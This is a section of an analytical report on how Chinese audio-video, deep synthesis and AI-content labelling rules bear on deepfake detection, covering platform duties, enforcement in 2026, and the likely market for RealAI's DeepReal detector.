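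## What does Chinese law require, and where does a detector fit?

Since 1 January 2020, a year and a half before RealAI launched DeepReal, Chinese rules have required online audio and video platforms to use technology that identifies inauthentic recordings. Later rules, in force since 2023 and 2025, deal mainly with labels and with the companies that make synthetic content. None of these rules requires a particular detector.

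### The 2019 rules on audio and video

The duty comes from *网络音视频信息服务管理规定*, rules on online audio and video services dated 18 November 2019. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, issued them with the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Radio and Television Administration. Deepfakes were one of the reasons for the rules. In a Q&A about them, a CAC official wrote that deepfakes and similar technologies were magnifying the risks of online audio and video.

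The rules cover websites and apps through which the public can make, publish or share recordings. Article 11 requires platforms and users to clearly label inauthentic material made with deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology. Article 12 requires platforms to use technology that identifies both illegal and inauthentic recordings. A platform that finds an unlabelled fake must stop distributing it at once, and may resume only after adding a clear label. If the content is illegal, the platform must also keep records, report it to the authorities and take steps such as deleting it.

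Article 12 sets no minimum accuracy, so a platform with a weak detector could still claim to comply. It also lets platforms build the technology themselves. It covers only audio and video, whereas Ma's launch report describes DeepReal as a tool for checking images.

### The deep synthesis provisions of 2022

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It includes chatbots and photo repair as well as face swaps and cloned voices. The main rules on it are the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. They are dated 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023.

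The provisions mainly bind service providers, such as a company that runs a face-swap app, and technical supporters, such as the firm that supplies the app's model. Users and app stores have some duties too. The definition of deep synthesis covers technology for making content, so selling a detector alone probably doesn't make RealAI a deep synthesis provider.

A deepfake detector is of limited use for most of the providers' duties:

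| Duty | Article | Can a deepfake detector help? |
|---|---|---|
| Review users' inputs and the results | 10 | A little: it can flag an uploaded picture that is already synthetic |
| Correct false information that users make or spread with the service | 11 | Partly: it can show that a clip is synthetic, but not that its message is false |
| Tell users to inform anyone whose face or voice they edit, and to get that person's separate consent | 14 | No |
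| Assess the security of tools that generate or edit faces and voices | 15 | A little: testers could check how easily a detector spots the results, though the article doesn't ask for this |
| Label synthetic content | 16, 17 | No: the provider already knows that its content is synthetic |
| File details with the authorities, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people | 19 | No |
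| Assess the security of new products and functions with that kind of influence | 20 | Little, for the same reason as under Article 15 |

A deepfake detector would be little help in reviewing a face-swap app's results, because everything the app produces is synthetic. The company needs to know whether a result is illegal or harmful, for example because it impersonates an official. Article 10 lets providers review content by "technical or manual means", so they can use human moderators. It also requires them to keep a library of features for recognising illegal and harmful information, which is a different task from recognising synthetic faces.

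A deepfake detector has a similar limitation when used to correct false information. It would pass a real video of a flood posted with the wrong date and place, but flag a clearly labelled satirical face swap that misleads no one.

Companies may carry out the security assessments under Article 15 themselves or hire a specialist institution. An AI security company like RealAI might want such contracts, but this would be a separate service from detecting deepfakes.

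### Labels since September 2025

The 2022 provisions require labels but leave out most of the details. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supplies them. The CAC issued the measures jointly with the two ministries behind the 2022 provisions and the broadcasting regulator, and published them on 14 March 2025. They took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

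Explicit labels are visible or audible to people. In a video, the standard requires text containing "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". The text must appear at the edge or in a corner of the opening picture for at least two seconds. It must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels in a 1080p video. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

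Implicit labels are written into the file's data. Providers must put one in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. The label includes a code for whether the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a number for that piece of content. The labelling measures encourage but don't require digital watermarks, which are hidden in the picture or sound. The CAC explained that watermarks were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Metadata is cheaper but easier to lose. Filming a screen with a phone, for example, creates a new file without the original label.

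Article 9 allows a provider to supply content without an explicit label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the content. The provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. If the user then publishes the content, Article 10 requires them to declare that it is synthetic and label it.

Platforms that distribute content must check it. Article 6 sets three levels of certainty, each with its own notice to viewers, and the standard gives each level a metadata code.

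| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata clearly states that the content is synthetic | Synthetic | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares the content synthetic | Possibly synthetic | 2 |
| No implicit label or declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation | Suspected synthetic | 3 |

### An unlabelled face swap

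Suppose someone uses an open-source program on their own computer to put a famous doctor's face on an actor who is selling a food supplement. They upload the video to a short-video platform, which should then do the following:

1. The platform reads the metadata. The program didn't write an implicit label, so there is nothing to find. If the uploader had used an app that follows the rules, the platform would normally have found code 1 and told viewers that the video was synthetic.
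2. The platform reminds the uploader to declare any synthetic content. The uploader doesn't.
3. The platform looks for other signs. There is no visible label, so it needs a detector or a human reviewer to notice traces of the face swap. If either does, the platform must mark the video as suspected synthetic and write this into the metadata, along with its own name or code and a content number.
4. The platform considers whether the video is illegal. Using the doctor's face without permission may violate the doctor's rights. In that case the 2019 rules require the platform to stop distributing the video, so a label isn't enough.

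Detection happens at the third step. If the detector and any reviewers miss the fake, the video goes out without a notice. Viewers who are used to seeing labels on synthetic videos may then be more likely to believe it.

Article 6 requires a notice once the platform has detected something, but doesn't specify how thoroughly it must check. The 2019 rules partly fill this gap for audio and video by requiring platforms to deploy detection technology. None of the three sets of rules imposes an equivalent duty on platforms that distribute photos or text.

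A false alarm at this step would mark a genuine video as suspected synthetic. This does less harm than blocking an honest bank customer, so a platform can use a lower threshold than a bank. But a wrong notice on news footage could discredit real evidence, and the labelling measures contain no procedure for correcting one. The mistake could also spread if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. The next platform may find code 3 in the metadata, and Article 6 doesn't specify which notice it should then show.

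### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators acted against both users and companies in 2026. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reported in February that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. In March, according to Yicai Global (2026), they directed 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. China Daily reported that regulators found that CapCut (a video editor), Dreamina (an image and video generator) and Catbox (an app for creating virtual characters) had broken the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. They summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems and penalised the staff responsible.

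A broader four-month campaign against the misuse of AI began on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC announced that by 2 September the authorities had removed over 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 49,000 accounts. Some accounts had used swapped faces and cloned voices to impersonate public figures, but others had posted violent cartoons or absurd AI versions of classic novels. The CAC gave no separate total for deepfakes and did not say how many items software had found, so these figures are of little use for judging deepfake detection.

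According to the announcement, Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo, Tencent and other platforms had improved their recognition models, expanded their libraries of faces, voiceprints and known violations, and introduced tools such as a real-time system for policing faces. The CAC didn't say whether the platforms built or bought this technology. Some of it may not detect deepfakes. For example, a platform could use a face library to recognize a famous actor in a video. If the account belongs to someone else, the platform has a reason to check the video even if the face looks real.

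Police inspected AI services more than 600 times in the first half of 2026 and took over 30 enforcement actions, such as warnings and closures. Jiang Guoli of the Ministry of Public Security gave these figures in July, Science and Technology Daily reported, and said the ministry was working on a cybercrime law, a system of security reviews for AI, and security standards for areas including deep-synthesis images. The standards could matter to companies like RealAI if they include tests for detectors, but Jiang didn't describe their content. Separate AI legislation was under way in November, a judge's assistant told China National Radio.

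### Does regulation create demand for DeepReal?

The case for a detector is strongest for audio and video platforms, which have to deploy technology that identifies fakes. Criminals have no reason to label their fakes, and reading metadata won't catch a face swap from a program that never adds a label. Regulators have the same problem when they check whether a suspicious clip is real, and RealAI's customers include internet regulators. The enforcement of 2026 probably gave platforms more reason to look for unlabelled content.

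A platform can meet much of its labelling duty without a deepfake detector. It can read implicit labels, ask users to declare synthetic content, and use text recognition to find visible labels. In June 2023, Xiao told Xinmin Weekly that many websites had begun labelling AI-generated content under the rules. As more companies label their content properly, fewer files will need a detector, but those that remain will include deliberate fakes made with unfamiliar tools, the kind detectors are worst at catching.

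Platforms and police also have other ways to find suspicious activity. Jiang described a police system that looks for patterns such as frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls that may be recording the victim's voice, and repeated collection of face images within a short time. It alerts local police, who try to stop the fraud. Such a system can work without judging whether a face or voice is synthetic.

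Even a platform that needs a detector doesn't have to use RealAI's. Large platforms can train their own, since they have engineers and huge collections of videos. Smaller platforms are more likely to buy one, but there is no public evidence that any platform bought DeepReal because of these rules.

The labelling rules also don't explain the demand for RealAI's best-documented business, face verification. A bank that checks a customer's face isn't distributing content to the public, so Article 6 doesn't apply to that check. In the Hangzhou case, the defendants used a virtual camera app to send the shopping platform a fake video in place of the phone's camera feed. They never published the video, so the platform didn't have to check it for labels. Banks want detectors to prevent theft, and other laws on identity checks and personal information may give them further reason to use them.

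Regulation probably increases demand for detection, mostly from video platforms and the authorities. How much of that demand reaches RealAI is unknown.

### RealAI's role in rules and standards

The 2019 rules, the 2022 provisions, the 2025 measures and the national standard don't name or certify any detector. The standard sets out how to write and display labels, but contains no accuracy test for software that looks for unlabelled fakes. A separate certification scheme may exist, but none of these four texts requires a RealAI product to have a certificate.

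There is also no evidence that RealAI helped to draft them. The national standard names the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the body that proposed it but lists no companies as drafters, so it doesn't show whether RealAI was involved. A brief search found no document that credits RealAI with work on rules or standards for synthetic media.

At the 2021 launch, RealAI's vice-president, Tang, publicly advised regulators to set up specialist detection teams. The advice is reasonable, because someone has to check whether platforms miss fakes, and regulators with their own experts would rely less on the platforms' word. But RealAI had a commercial interest in it, since such teams would need software and regular updates, and the company had just launched a product to sell them. The three sets of rules don't require regulators to create these teams, and they leave most of the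 routine checking to the companies that make or distribute the content.
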